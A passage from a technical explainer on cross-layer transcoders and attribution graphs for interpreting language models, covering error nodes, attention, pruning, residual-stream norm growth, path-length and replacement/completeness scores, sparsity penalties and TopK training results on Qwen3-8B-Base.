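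Errors in earlier layers enter the sums in the same way. If the decoder vector of $f$ for layer 1 were $(1,0.25)$ instead of $(1,0)$, the plain replacement model would raise the activation of $g$ from 1 to 1.5. The local replacement model adds the error $(0,-0.5)$, which keeps the activation at 1. The input to $g$ is then 1 from the embedding, 0.5 from $f$ and −0.5 from the error node. The edge from $f$ to $g$ comes from a reconstruction error, and it stays in the graph even though the error node cancels its effect.

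The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* checked this decomposition numerically in a toy CLT with eight layers, no attention and 96 features per layer. Each feature's incoming edges summed to its input to within rounding, with a largest deviation of about $10^{-15}$. In models with bias terms, the sum also includes the biases.

Attention adds a matrix to each term. Write $P^{\,k \to \ell_t}$ for the linear map that carries a vector from the source's token position, just after the MLP of layer $k$, to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. The full formula, which Ameisen and colleagues state in an equivalent form, is

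$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t \cdot \left( P^{\,k \to \ell_t} \, d_s^{\,\ell_s \to k} \right)$$

At each layer on the way, a vector can stay in the residual stream or pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and by the fixed attention weight. Each route contributes the product of these factors and the fixed normalization constants, and $P$ is the sum over all routes.

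The map differs from layer to layer because fewer heads come after a later write. Suppose $f$ is active on an earlier token than $t$, and a single head connects the two positions, giving the earlier token an attention weight of 0.5 and copying its vector unchanged. If the head is in layer 3, it reads both earlier writes of $f$, which sum to $(3,0)$, and the edge to $t$ is 1.5. If the head is in layer 2, it reads the stream before the second MLP has written to it, so it carries only $(2,0)$ and the edge is 1.

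To cover all the routes without listing them one by one, researchers run a backward pass from the target's encoder vector, treating the frozen components as constants. A backward pass is the procedure that normally computes gradients for training. Here it gives one vector for each layer and token position. The dot product of that vector with a source's decoder vector for the same layer, times the source's activation, is one term of the edge. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains, each backward pass yields all the edges into one target. The compute needed for a full graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

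Multiplying by the activation also removes many misleading connections. One feature's decoders and another's encoder can have a large dot product even if the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined 18L on about 150 million tokens and found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected such features. They suspect these weights are a side effect of storing many features in a small space. On any given prompt, at least one feature in each of these pairs is missing from the graph, so the graph has no edge between them.

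Merging the layers makes the graph smaller but removes information. An edge of 3 from $f$ to $t$ doesn't show that 2 came through layer 1 and 1 through layer 2. If $f$ had written $(-2,0)$ to layer 2, the two terms would have cancelled and the graph would have shown no direct effect, although both writes reached $t$. The separate terms are available during the calculation, so a researcher can keep them if the layer matters.

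It is harder to recover which attention heads carried an effect, because *Circuit Tracing* adds up all the routes, of which there can be many, without trying to distinguish them. In a case study on GPT-2, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that more than forty heads were needed to account for 80 percent of the attribution. After further training to make the attention patterns sparse, five were enough.

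### What fixed attention hides

Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it can't show why information moved from one token to another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", which show that the model copied the name but not how it found the right word to copy. Language models are known to do this with induction heads, which attend to a token if the one before it matches the current token. Here, the first "Sally" follows "Aunt", which is also the current token. The heads detect this match by comparing queries and keys to set the attention weights, a step that the local replacement model freezes. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

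In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled in the missing step by splitting each attention score into products of one feature at the current token and one at the earlier token. The heads that copied "Sally" seemed to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for such names from the comparison in these heads, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names. To link heads to edges, they had to replace transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, and Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders don't solve this. With the autoencoders, each edge spans only one layer. Several heads in that layer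 can still carry the edge, but chains of heads across layers cannot. However, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

Another approach replaces the attention layers with sparse units as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined these units with per-layer transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered a graph of induction, but found little else of interest in such a small model. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools, has since added graphs that include these units.

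### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers remove the nodes and edges that matter least for the output. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues first divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. In the example, $f$ accounts for 3/5 of the input to $t$ and the embedding for 2/5. The strength of a path is the product of these shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If there are several output nodes, each is weighted in proportion to its token's probability.

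By default, the researchers keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. They then recompute the influence shares and keep the edges that account for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt about an acronym, the default node threshold of 80 percent left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95 percent left 236.

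Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making such graphs (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), uses the same two thresholds and a limit of 7,500 feature nodes by default. A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers usually group related features by hand before reading it.

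## Why attribution paths become shorter

Many of the nodes that remain after pruning can represent the same concept. In a graph built from per-layer transcoders, a city named in the prompt may appear as a chain of similar features, each activating the next at a later layer. Ameisen and colleagues call this amplification. The chains form because information in the residual stream fades with depth unless later layers strengthen it. Ameisen and colleagues count shorter paths among the most important advantages of cross-layer transcoders, and amplification chains are one of the main places where paths become shorter.

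### Information fades as the residual stream grows

Because blocks normalize their input, the amount a block receives from a vector depends on the vector's size relative to the whole stream. Suppose an early layer writes a vector of length 1 into a stream of length 10, and other layers then bring the stream to length 50. The vector is unchanged, but after normalization it is a fifth as large as it would have been at length 10, and so is its contribution to any feature that reads it.

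In *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured this growth in the 48-layer GPT2-XL. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm (length) of the stream rose by about 4.5 percent per layer. At that rate it doubles roughly every 16 layers, and a vector from layer 5 has about a fifth of its original weight by layer 41. Most of the other models they examined also had long stretches of exponential growth, but there were exceptions, including some EleutherAI models in which the norm fell across some layers.

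It is less clear why the stream grows. Heimersheim and Turner guess that growth helps clear out old information. To erase a vector, a layer would have to write its exact negative, but the layer receives normalized input, which makes the vector's true length hard to recover. Writing new information at a larger scale would be easier, and would make the old information small by comparison.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) instead treats growth as a side effect of addition. Two vectors at right angles with lengths 3 and 4 add up to a vector of length 5, so an update lengthens the stream unless the update points substantially against it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out a simple case. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream is about $\sqrt{L}$ long after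 $L$ layers. After 36 layers, a layer's output would have to be about six times as long as the first layer's to overwrite what is there. On either account, a vector that one layer writes once becomes harder to read as the stream grows.

The fading may not be equally fast at every depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions, relative to the length of the residual stream, drop sharply near the middle and stay small until the last few layers, so earlier information should fade more slowly in most of the second half. Some newer designs also limit the stream's growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several, including one that scales down the input to each block as depth increases. How much a cross-layer transcoder can shorten attribution paths may therefore vary from model to model.

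If late layers use an early concept, some layer in between has to write it again. In the GPT2-XL example, the residual stream grows by 4.5 percent per layer, so a concept keeps its share of the stream only if its vector grows at the same rate. A vector of length 1 at layer 5 would have to reach about 4.9 by layer 41, with the layers after layer 5 supplying about four fifths of the final length.

There is some evidence that layers strengthen existing information in this way. Heimersheim and Turner calculated how fast the stream in GPT2-XL would grow if the blocks' outputs were unrelated to its existing contents. They had measured much faster growth, so the blocks must write partly in the direction the stream already points. This finding is about the stream as a whole and doesn't identify the concepts involved.

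Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder around a single MLP, with features that read the residual stream before the MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The features fell clearly into three groups, found only in the stream, only in the output, or in both. The MLP apparently received the shared concepts and wrote them again, often in a different direction, since a shared feature's two decoder vectors were only weakly similar on average. Strengthening a concept can therefore change its direction as well as its magnitude, and a cross-layer feature can represent both changes because it has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

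### One node for each layer, or one node in all

Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for every layer that strengthens a concept. If ten MLPs strengthen "Copenhagen", ten copies of the feature appear in the graph.

These copies are also connected to each other. The feature at the tenth layer reads a stream that contains the original embedding and the writes of the nine features before it, so it can have an edge from each of them. With $n$ copies all connected to the token, to each other and to the output, there are $2^n - 1$ paths through at least one copy, so three copies give 7 paths and seven give 127.

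A cross-layer transcoder can cover the whole series with one early feature, whose decoders for later layers write what the MLPs there add. If the MLPs did all the strengthening in the GPT2-XL example, a feature that wrote a vector of length 1 at layer 5 would add one of length 0.045 at layer 6, and its additions would grow to about 0.21 at layer 41. One activation scales all of these writes, so a single feature can reproduce the series well as long as the later MLPs' additions stay roughly proportional to that activation.

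Lindsey and colleagues described the effect on a graph in their 2024 note on crosscoders. If a feature at layer 10 responds to what a layer-1 feature writes there, a researcher can "hop back" to layer 1 in one step instead of following a chain of near-identical features through the layers between.

Paths can shorten only so far when attention copies a concept to another token, because a feature writes only at the token position where it is active. If MLPs at the second position keep strengthening the concept, the transcoder needs at least one more feature there to reproduce their output. Even a perfect cross-layer transcoder would therefore need several steps for many prompts.

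### Influence and path length

To compare the length of paths in two graphs, researchers have to decide how much each path counts. Ameisen and colleagues use the same shares of input as in pruning. From the edge weights $A_{s \to t}$ they form a matrix $A$ with one row for each target and one column for each source:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

Each entry is a share of a node's input, so the entries in each row add up to 1. The exceptions are the rows for embeddings and error nodes, which contain only zeros because these nodes have no inputs. Because the formula takes absolute values, inputs of 5 and −5 to the same node get equal shares, even though they cancel.

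Since a path's strength is the product of its shares, the matrix $A^2$ gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three edges, and so on. Adding up all the powers gives the influence of each node on each other node along every possible route:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms, because every edge leads forward through the network and no path can be longer than the network allows.

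Ameisen and colleagues checked on 20 prompts whether this influence predicts what features do in the original model. They switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence on the output predicted the size of the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

As an example, take a per-layer graph with one embedding, three features for the same concept, one output and no error nodes. The first feature, $f_1$, takes all its input from the embedding. The second, $f_2$, takes half from $f_1$ and half from the embedding. The third, $f_3$, takes 0.5 from $f_2$, 0.25 from $f_1$ and 0.25 from the embedding. The output takes 0.5 from $f_3$, 0.25 from $f_2$ and 0.25 from $f_1$. With the nodes in the order embedding, $f_1$, $f_2$, $f_3$, output, the two matrices are

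$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.625 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of $B$ gives each node's influence on the output. The direct share of $f_1$ is 0.25, but its influence is 0.625, because it also acts through $f_2$ and $f_3$. The embedding has an influence of 1, since every path begins there.

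The seven paths from the embedding to the output have these strengths:

| Edges | Features on the path | Combined strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $f_1$ alone, $f_2$ alone or $f_3$ alone | 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5 |
| 3 | $f_1$ and $f_2$, $f_1$ and $f_3$, or $f_2$ and $f_3$ | 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.375 |
| 4 | $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ | 0.125 |

The average path length weights each number of edges by this strength:

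$$2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.375 + 4 \times 0.125 = 2.625$$

If one cross-layer feature replaces the chain, the only path goes from the embedding to the feature to the output and has length 2. The concept and the output are unchanged, so the whole difference of 0.625 comes from merging duplicates.

Subtracting one from the average path length, which counts edges, gives the number of features a researcher has to interpret along a typical path. The average doesn't measure how many layers the information crosses, because a single edge can span the entire network. A direct edge from a token to the output has a length of 1. Attention heads add nothing to the length because they have no nodes.

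### Replacement and completeness scores

In real graphs, some paths begin at error nodes instead of embeddings. Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors account for. Zhuo and colleagues give formulas for both, following the method of Ameisen and colleagues.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output $t$ that begins at the embeddings:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{te}$$

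where the sum runs over all embeddings. A path counts only if every node between the token and the output is a feature, so a single error node disqualifies it.

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each feature, and for the output, let $c_v$ be the share of direct input that comes from features and embeddings rather than errors. The score is the average of these shares,

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v\, c_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

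where the weight $w_v$ is the node's influence on the output, $B_{tv}$, or 1 for the output itself.

Suppose every node in the three-feature chain now takes 20 percent of its input from an error node, and its other inputs shrink in proportion. Completeness is then 0.80. The replacement score falls to 0.56, because a path loses a fifth of its strength at each edge and some paths have four edges. With a single cross-layer feature and the same error rate, completeness is still 0.80, but the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The shorter graph has a higher replacement score even though its nodes are no better explained.

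The two scores are in fact linked by path length. Each node $v$ passes on error in proportion to its influence, so the total influence of the errors is the sum of $w_v(1 - c_v)$ over all nodes with inputs. It follows that

$$1 - \text{replacement} = W \times (1 - \text{completeness}), \qquad W = \sum_v w_v$$

The factor $W$ is the average length, in edges, of all paths to the output, whether they begin at a token or an error. In the example it is 2.18 for the chain and 1.8 for the single feature.

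This average differs from the path length that Ameisen and colleagues report, which covers only paths from tokens. They divide the strengths of those paths by the replacement score so that the strengths add up to 1. With the 20 percent error rate, their measure is 2.52 for the chain instead of 2.625, because longer paths are more likely to run into an error and drop out. If errors are spread evenly, the published measure is therefore slightly lower for graphs with long chains than it would be without errors.

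### The comparison on 18L

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from a cross-layer transcoder and from per-layer transcoders on 18L, with 10 million features in total for each kind. They report path length for an analogy between capital cities, and the other two scores for a line of patent-office text, "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone".

| Measure | Prompt | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
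|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | Patent-office text | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | Patent-office text | 0.80 | 0.78 |

By this analogy, a typical path passes through 1.3 features in the cross-layer graph and 2.7 in the per-layer graph, so a researcher following a path in the cross-layer graph has about half as many features to interpret.

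On the patent-office text, the two graphs differ greatly in replacement score but have almost equal completeness. According to the formula that links the scores, paths average about 2.0 edges in the cross-layer graph and about 2.9 in the per-layer one, counting paths that begin at errors. Errors supply a fifth or slightly more of the input to a typical node in both graphs, but the longer paths pass through more nodes. If the per-layer graph's average path length stayed at 2.9 and its completeness rose to 0.80, its replacement score would rise only from 0.37 to about 0.43. Most of the gap on this prompt therefore comes from the cross-layer graph's shorter paths, not from better reconstruction at each step.

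Any design that shortens paths tends to raise the replacement score, whether or not the original model reaches its output in as few steps. A score of 0.61 means that features account for 61 percent of the influence in the graph, but the model may compute a different share of its answer in the way the graph depicts.

Each figure in the table comes from a single graph that Ameisen and colleagues link to as an illustration. They also averaged the measures over unpruned graphs for an evaluation set of 260 short texts from pretraining data, but published the averages only as plots. They report that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change of method, while adding features brought large but diminishing returns.

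A cross-layer transcoder is also larger than a per-layer one with the same number of features, because each of its features has many more decoder weights. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares GPT-2 transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters. On 260 curated prompts, the cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, though the per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse".

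Zhuo and colleagues report averages over 100 prompts for cross-layer transcoders trained on a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Replacement scores were 0.58 to 0.62, depending on the sparsity rule, and completeness was about 0.9 in every case. Completeness is higher than in the single graph from 18L, while the replacement scores are about the same. Longer paths in a model with twice as many layers would produce this combination, but the models, prompts and transcoders also differ in other ways.

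### The Copenhagen chain

Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which 18L completes with "Denmark", to illustrate how a chain collapses. The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a path of length 7 with only Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, features at layer 1 replace all of them.

Shorter paths make the graph easier to read. Seven steps that all mean "Copenhagen" explain little more than one does, but a researcher has to inspect each feature to find that out. A cross-layer transcoder merges these copies during training, so researchers don't need a separate method for deciding afterwards which features are similar enough to count as one.

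A shorter chain also has fewer places to break. If a per-layer dictionary lacks a Copenhagen feature at one of the layers, that layer's contribution goes into an error node, and the path back to the token ends there. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking". If the dictionary in the error-free three-feature example lacked $f_2$, an error node would take over its outgoing edges, and the replacement score would drop from 1 to 0.5. Half of the influence would still reach the output through $f_1$ and $f_3$, but the rest would start from the error node and could not be traced further.

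The cross-layer version depends on one feature instead of three. If that feature is missing and no other feature compensates, the whole contribution becomes error. But training has to find only one feature for the concept, which leaves more of the dictionary for other concepts.

Ameisen and colleagues concede that the cross-layer graph loses information about the order in which concepts affect each other. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then continue to activate each other through the following layers, so part of the later Copenhagen activity depends on Denmark. The cross-layer graph does not show this dependence, because the layer-1 Copenhagen features' writes to all later layers are already fixed and include whatever the Denmark features would have contributed to Copenhagen.

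The difference would matter if someone suppressed the Denmark features. If the two concepts do reinforce each other in 18L, the later Copenhagen signal should weaken. The writes of a layer-1 Copenhagen feature would stay the same, because its activation is fixed before any Denmark feature at a later layer becomes active. For the same reason, a cross-layer feature can skip a genuine step of a computation, not just repetitions of a concept.

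Like the cross-layer graph, the per-layer graph describes transcoders rather than the model directly. Those transcoders might represent one smooth process in the MLPs as an exchange between two sets of features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore concede only that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model's mechanism to the extent that the mutual reinforcement also exists in 18L.

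## How sparsity is enforced across layers

A cross-layer transcoder merges an amplification chain into one feature only if one feature with many decoders gives a lower training loss than many features with one decoder each. Whether it does depends on how training keeps most features inactive. The original method penalizes active features, while later methods either aim for a chosen number of active features or fix that number exactly.

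### The penalty in the 2025 recipe

Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU features and add a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is a feature's activation, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end into one vector. The researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$.

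An inactive feature has an activation of zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty includes the decoder norm so that training can't reduce it by shrinking a feature's activation and scaling up its decoder vectors to compensate. In the three-layer example, feature $f$ has an activation of 2 and its decoder vectors have a joint norm of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25 + 1} = 1.5$, so the product is 3. If training halved the activation and doubled the decoder vectors, $f$ would write the same output to each layer. A penalty on the activation alone would fall by half, but the product would stay at 3.

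The tanh function is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. With $c = 4$, a product of 0.1 gives 0.38, a product of 0.5 gives 0.96, and anything above 1 gives practically 1. Each clearly active feature therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty, however strong it is, so the total is close to $\lambda$ times the number of active features.

Earlier SAEs mostly used an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the activation and so causes shrinkage, meaning that active features are consistently too weak. Suppose a feature needs an activation of 3 to reconstruct its target exactly. With a squared error of $(a-3)^2$ and a penalty of $a$, the total loss is lowest at $a = 2.5$. With a penalty of $\tanh(4a)$, the slope at 3 is almost zero, so the activation stays very close to 3. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the tanh penalty for SAEs in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*,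 and a later update on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's online journal, reports that it gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active features.

An informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives the settings the company used for SAEs and crosscoders at the time, which were $c = 4$ and a $\lambda$ that rises linearly from zero to between 10 and 20 over the whole training run. If $\lambda$ is 20 and the output of one MLP has a squared length of 1,000, a clearly active feature lowers the total loss only if it removes more than 20 from the squared error, or 2 percent of the squared length. In a CLT, improvements at every layer count towards the same 20, so a feature that writes to 16 layers has to remove only about 1.25 at each of them on average.

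A small change to a threshold has no effect unless an input crosses it, so the ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere. To train the thresholds, researchers use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope when an input lies within a window around the threshold. The original version, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, applies this gradient only to the thresholds, but Anthropic also applies it to the encoder and the other weights.

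A feature that stays below its threshold on every input is dead. It takes up memory and contributes nothing, and training can do little to improve it because it is never active. In Anthropic's note, the researchers therefore add a second, much smaller penalty, with a coefficient of 0.000003, on every feature that does not fire, which nudges the feature towards its threshold. They describe this penalty as extremely helpful against dead features.

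None of these settings fixes the number of active features (L0) in advance. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable results in their graph interface. On 18L, they used the same $\lambda$ for every size of CLT. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to raise $\lambda$ for larger CLTs because L0 otherwise grew with the dictionary. Draye and colleagues, who follow Anthropic's recommendations, saw L0 drop below 100 within the first third of training on Llama 3.2 1B and then keep falling.

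Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with the tanh penalty had modestly lower error than the alternatives at a given L0, but they suspect that other activation functions and penalties could do about as well.

### What a later decoder costs

A feature that writes to more layers has a longer joint decoder vector, so its penalty is larger, but the penalty grows slowly with the number of layers. If a feature has $N$ decoder vectors of equal length $w$, the joint norm is $\sqrt{N}\,w$, while the sum of the separate norms is $N w$. For sixteen decoder vectors, the joint norm is $4w$ and the sum is $16w$.

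Lindsey and colleagues considered both the sum and the joint norm in their 2024 note on crosscoders, and used the sum in all their experiments. Under an L1 penalty, the sum roughly measures the number of active feature-layer pairs, which makes the loss comparable to that of separate SAEs and helps reveal features specific to one layer. They noted that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features. The CLT recipe uses the joint norm, which suits attribution graphs because they also count each feature only once.

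The tanh further reduces the penalty on later decoders. The table compares three ways of writing to 16 layers: sixteen separate features with one decoder each, one feature under the joint norm, and one feature under a summed norm. The "argument" is the number inside the tanh for a single decoder, and the penalties are in units of $\lambda$. The figures are calculated from the formula, not measured on a trained CLT.

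| Argument per decoder | Sixteen features | One feature, joint norm | One feature, summed norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16 \tanh(1) \approx 12.2$ | $\tanh(4) \approx 1.0$ | $\tanh(16) \approx 1.0$ |
| 0.1 | $16 \tanh(0.1) \approx 1.6$ | $\tanh(0.4) \approx 0.38$ | $\tanh(1.6) \approx 0.92$ |

In the first row, the sparsity penalty for one shared feature is a twelfth of the total for sixteen separate ones, and the choice of norm makes almost no difference because the tanh has already levelled off. The norm matters in the second row, where the shared feature's penalty is about a quarter of the separate features' total under the joint norm and a little over half under the summed norm.

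Newly initialised features fall between these two rows. A decoder vector in a 16-layer CLT starts with a length of about 0.14 if its weights are drawn from the random range that Ameisen and colleagues use. If $c$ is 4 and the activation is 1, the argument is about 0.58 per decoder. Training changes the lengths and the activations, and a strong feature can easily reach the flat part of the curve.

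This small penalty encourages a CLT to merge duplicate features. The penalty is just as small when a feature writes something that the original model computes only later, in a separate step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, therefore call additional decoder vectors "almost free". They propose summing the separate norms, so that $N$ decoders would incur about the same penalty as $N$ features. They consider this the most promising fix to try first, although they had not trained a CLT with it.

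The table suggests that the fix would do little for strong features if the sum goes inside the tanh. In a comment on their post, Jakob Hansen reports trying summed norms while training CLTs for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. He "didn't see much difference" in how L0 varied from layer to layer, but the decoder norms spread over a wider range, which made $c$ harder to set. Hansen gives no figures and doesn't say which models he used. The CLTs he links to come from BluelightAI, whose post *Cross layer transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM family* covers only two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. His result would be expected if most active features were already on the flat part of the tanh, though an informal trial can't establish that.

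Researchers could apply the tanh to each layer's norm and then sum the results, which would give a shared feature exactly the same penalty as separate ones. But the penalty for an amplification chain would then be no lower with one feature than with sixteen, so it would no longer favor merging the chain.

### Aiming at a target: Gemma Scope 2

Since the tanh penalty controls L0 only through $\lambda$, researchers who want a particular L0 may have to train several times. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, put the desired number into the loss instead. Gemma Scope 2 is Google DeepMind's collection of sparse dictionaries for its open Gemma 3 models. Its penalty is

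$$\lambda \cdot \frac{2}{L_0^{\star}} \left(L_0 - L_0^{\star}\right)^2$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active features and $L_0^{\star}$ is the target. Since the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target, it is steep far away and nearly flat close by. It also rises if too few features are active.

The formula counts features and ignores their decoder norms, so a feature that writes to every later layer incurs the same penalty as one that writes only to its own. Later decoders now add nothing to the penalty, instead of almost nothing.

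The collection includes CLTs for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The CLTs have dictionaries of about 256,000 and 512,000 features and L0 targets of 50 and 150. These targets appear to be totals over all layers. If so, they are lower than the "low hundreds" of the 2025 recipe, for models that are also small.

McDougall and colleagues saved computing time by starting from single-layer transcoders they had already trained. Simply combining these gave many duplicate features, because the same concept appeared in layer after layer. To avoid this, they selected features from the first layer to the last, and for each one they picked, they excluded the most similar features in later layers. The combined set still had far more active features than they wanted, so they set the initial target at the sum of the single-layer L0 values and lowered it to the final target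 over 50,000 training steps.

They also penalised features that fire very often, because they found that rarer features tend to be easier to interpret. An aggressive version of this penalty removed every feature active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They report that result for SAEs on the residual stream and don't give a corresponding figure for the CLTs.

### Fixing the number with TopK

A TopK rule, which keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores, needs no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues developed it for SAEs, and Draye and colleagues mention an earlier library that trains CLTs with it, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Zhuo and colleagues compare three ways of applying the rule to a CLT on a 36-layer model.

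In Per-Layer TopK, each layer keeps its own $k$ features for each token. With $k = 10$, the total across all layers is 360 features per token. This is simple, but it gives an easy layer as many features as a hard one.

Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the best 360 for each token, wherever they are. The score of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ is its input, if positive, times its joint decoder norm:

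$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(z_i^{\ell}, 0) \cdot \left\| \left[ d_i^{\,\ell \to \ell};\; \dots;\; d_i^{\,\ell \to L} \right] \right\|$$

The score only determines which features survive, and a surviving feature keeps its input as its activation. In the three-layer example, $f$ has a score of $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ and $g$ has a score of $1 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, so $f$ would survive if only one feature could be kept. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, had already included the decoder norm in the TopK score for single layers.

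A feature's score is the total length of what it would write to all its layers. If each feature exactly supplied a part of the true outputs, and these parts were at right angles to each other, leaving out a feature would add the square of its score to the loss. Keeping the features with the highest scores would then give the lowest possible loss for that number of features. Real features overlap and make errors, so the rule is only an approximation.

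Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares the total number of active features among all the tokens in a training batch as well as all the layers, so a difficult token can have more active features than an easy one. When a CLT runs on a single prompt, there is no large batch to rank, so Zhuo and colleagues estimate a fixed threshold for each feature after training.

If features from all layers are ranked together, whether a layer-1 feature is active depends on the scores in layer 36. A replacement model that runs on its own outputs cannot use this rule, because its layer-1 features have to write before the later encoders have their inputs. Researchers would need another rule, such as fixed thresholds. The problem does not arise in training or in attribution graphs, where the original model's activations are available for every layer. Per-Layer TopK works with or without those activations because it ranks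 each layer's features separately.

TopK training can also leave features dead, since a feature that never makes the cut gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. Zhuo and colleagues adapted a remedy from Gao and colleagues. They count a feature as dead if it has not fired in the last 250 optimizer steps, or about 8.2 million tokens. For each token they select the 360 dead features with the highest scores and train them to reconstruct what the live features missed. If $\hat{e}^{\ell}$ is the dead features' output at layer $\ell$, the additional loss is

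$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \left(y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\right) - \hat{e}^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

with a weight of 1/32 in the total. A dead feature that learns to supply something useful gets a higher score and can return to the main ranking. The researchers also start with 3,600 active features per token and reduce the number to 360 over the first quarter of training.

### The test on Qwen3-8B-Base

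Zhuo and colleagues trained all three TopK versions and a JumpReLU version on Qwen3-8B-Base. Each CLT had 32,768 features per layer, about 1.2 million in total, and was trained on 3.2 billion tokens of ordinary text, reasoning traces and instructions. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on separate validation data and the two graph scores, replacement and completeness, on 100 prompts.

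| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 3.0% (in training) | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Per-Layer and Cross-Layer TopK offer the cleanest comparison because they have the same L0 and differ only in how they select features. Ranking across layers lowered FVU by 0.57 percentage points and raised the replacement score by 0.04. The formula that links the two graph scores gives an average path length of roughly four edges for both methods, so most of the gain in replacement score comes from slightly smaller errors at each step, not from shorter paths. Zhuo and colleagues publish only the averages, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary between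 prompts or would vary between training runs.

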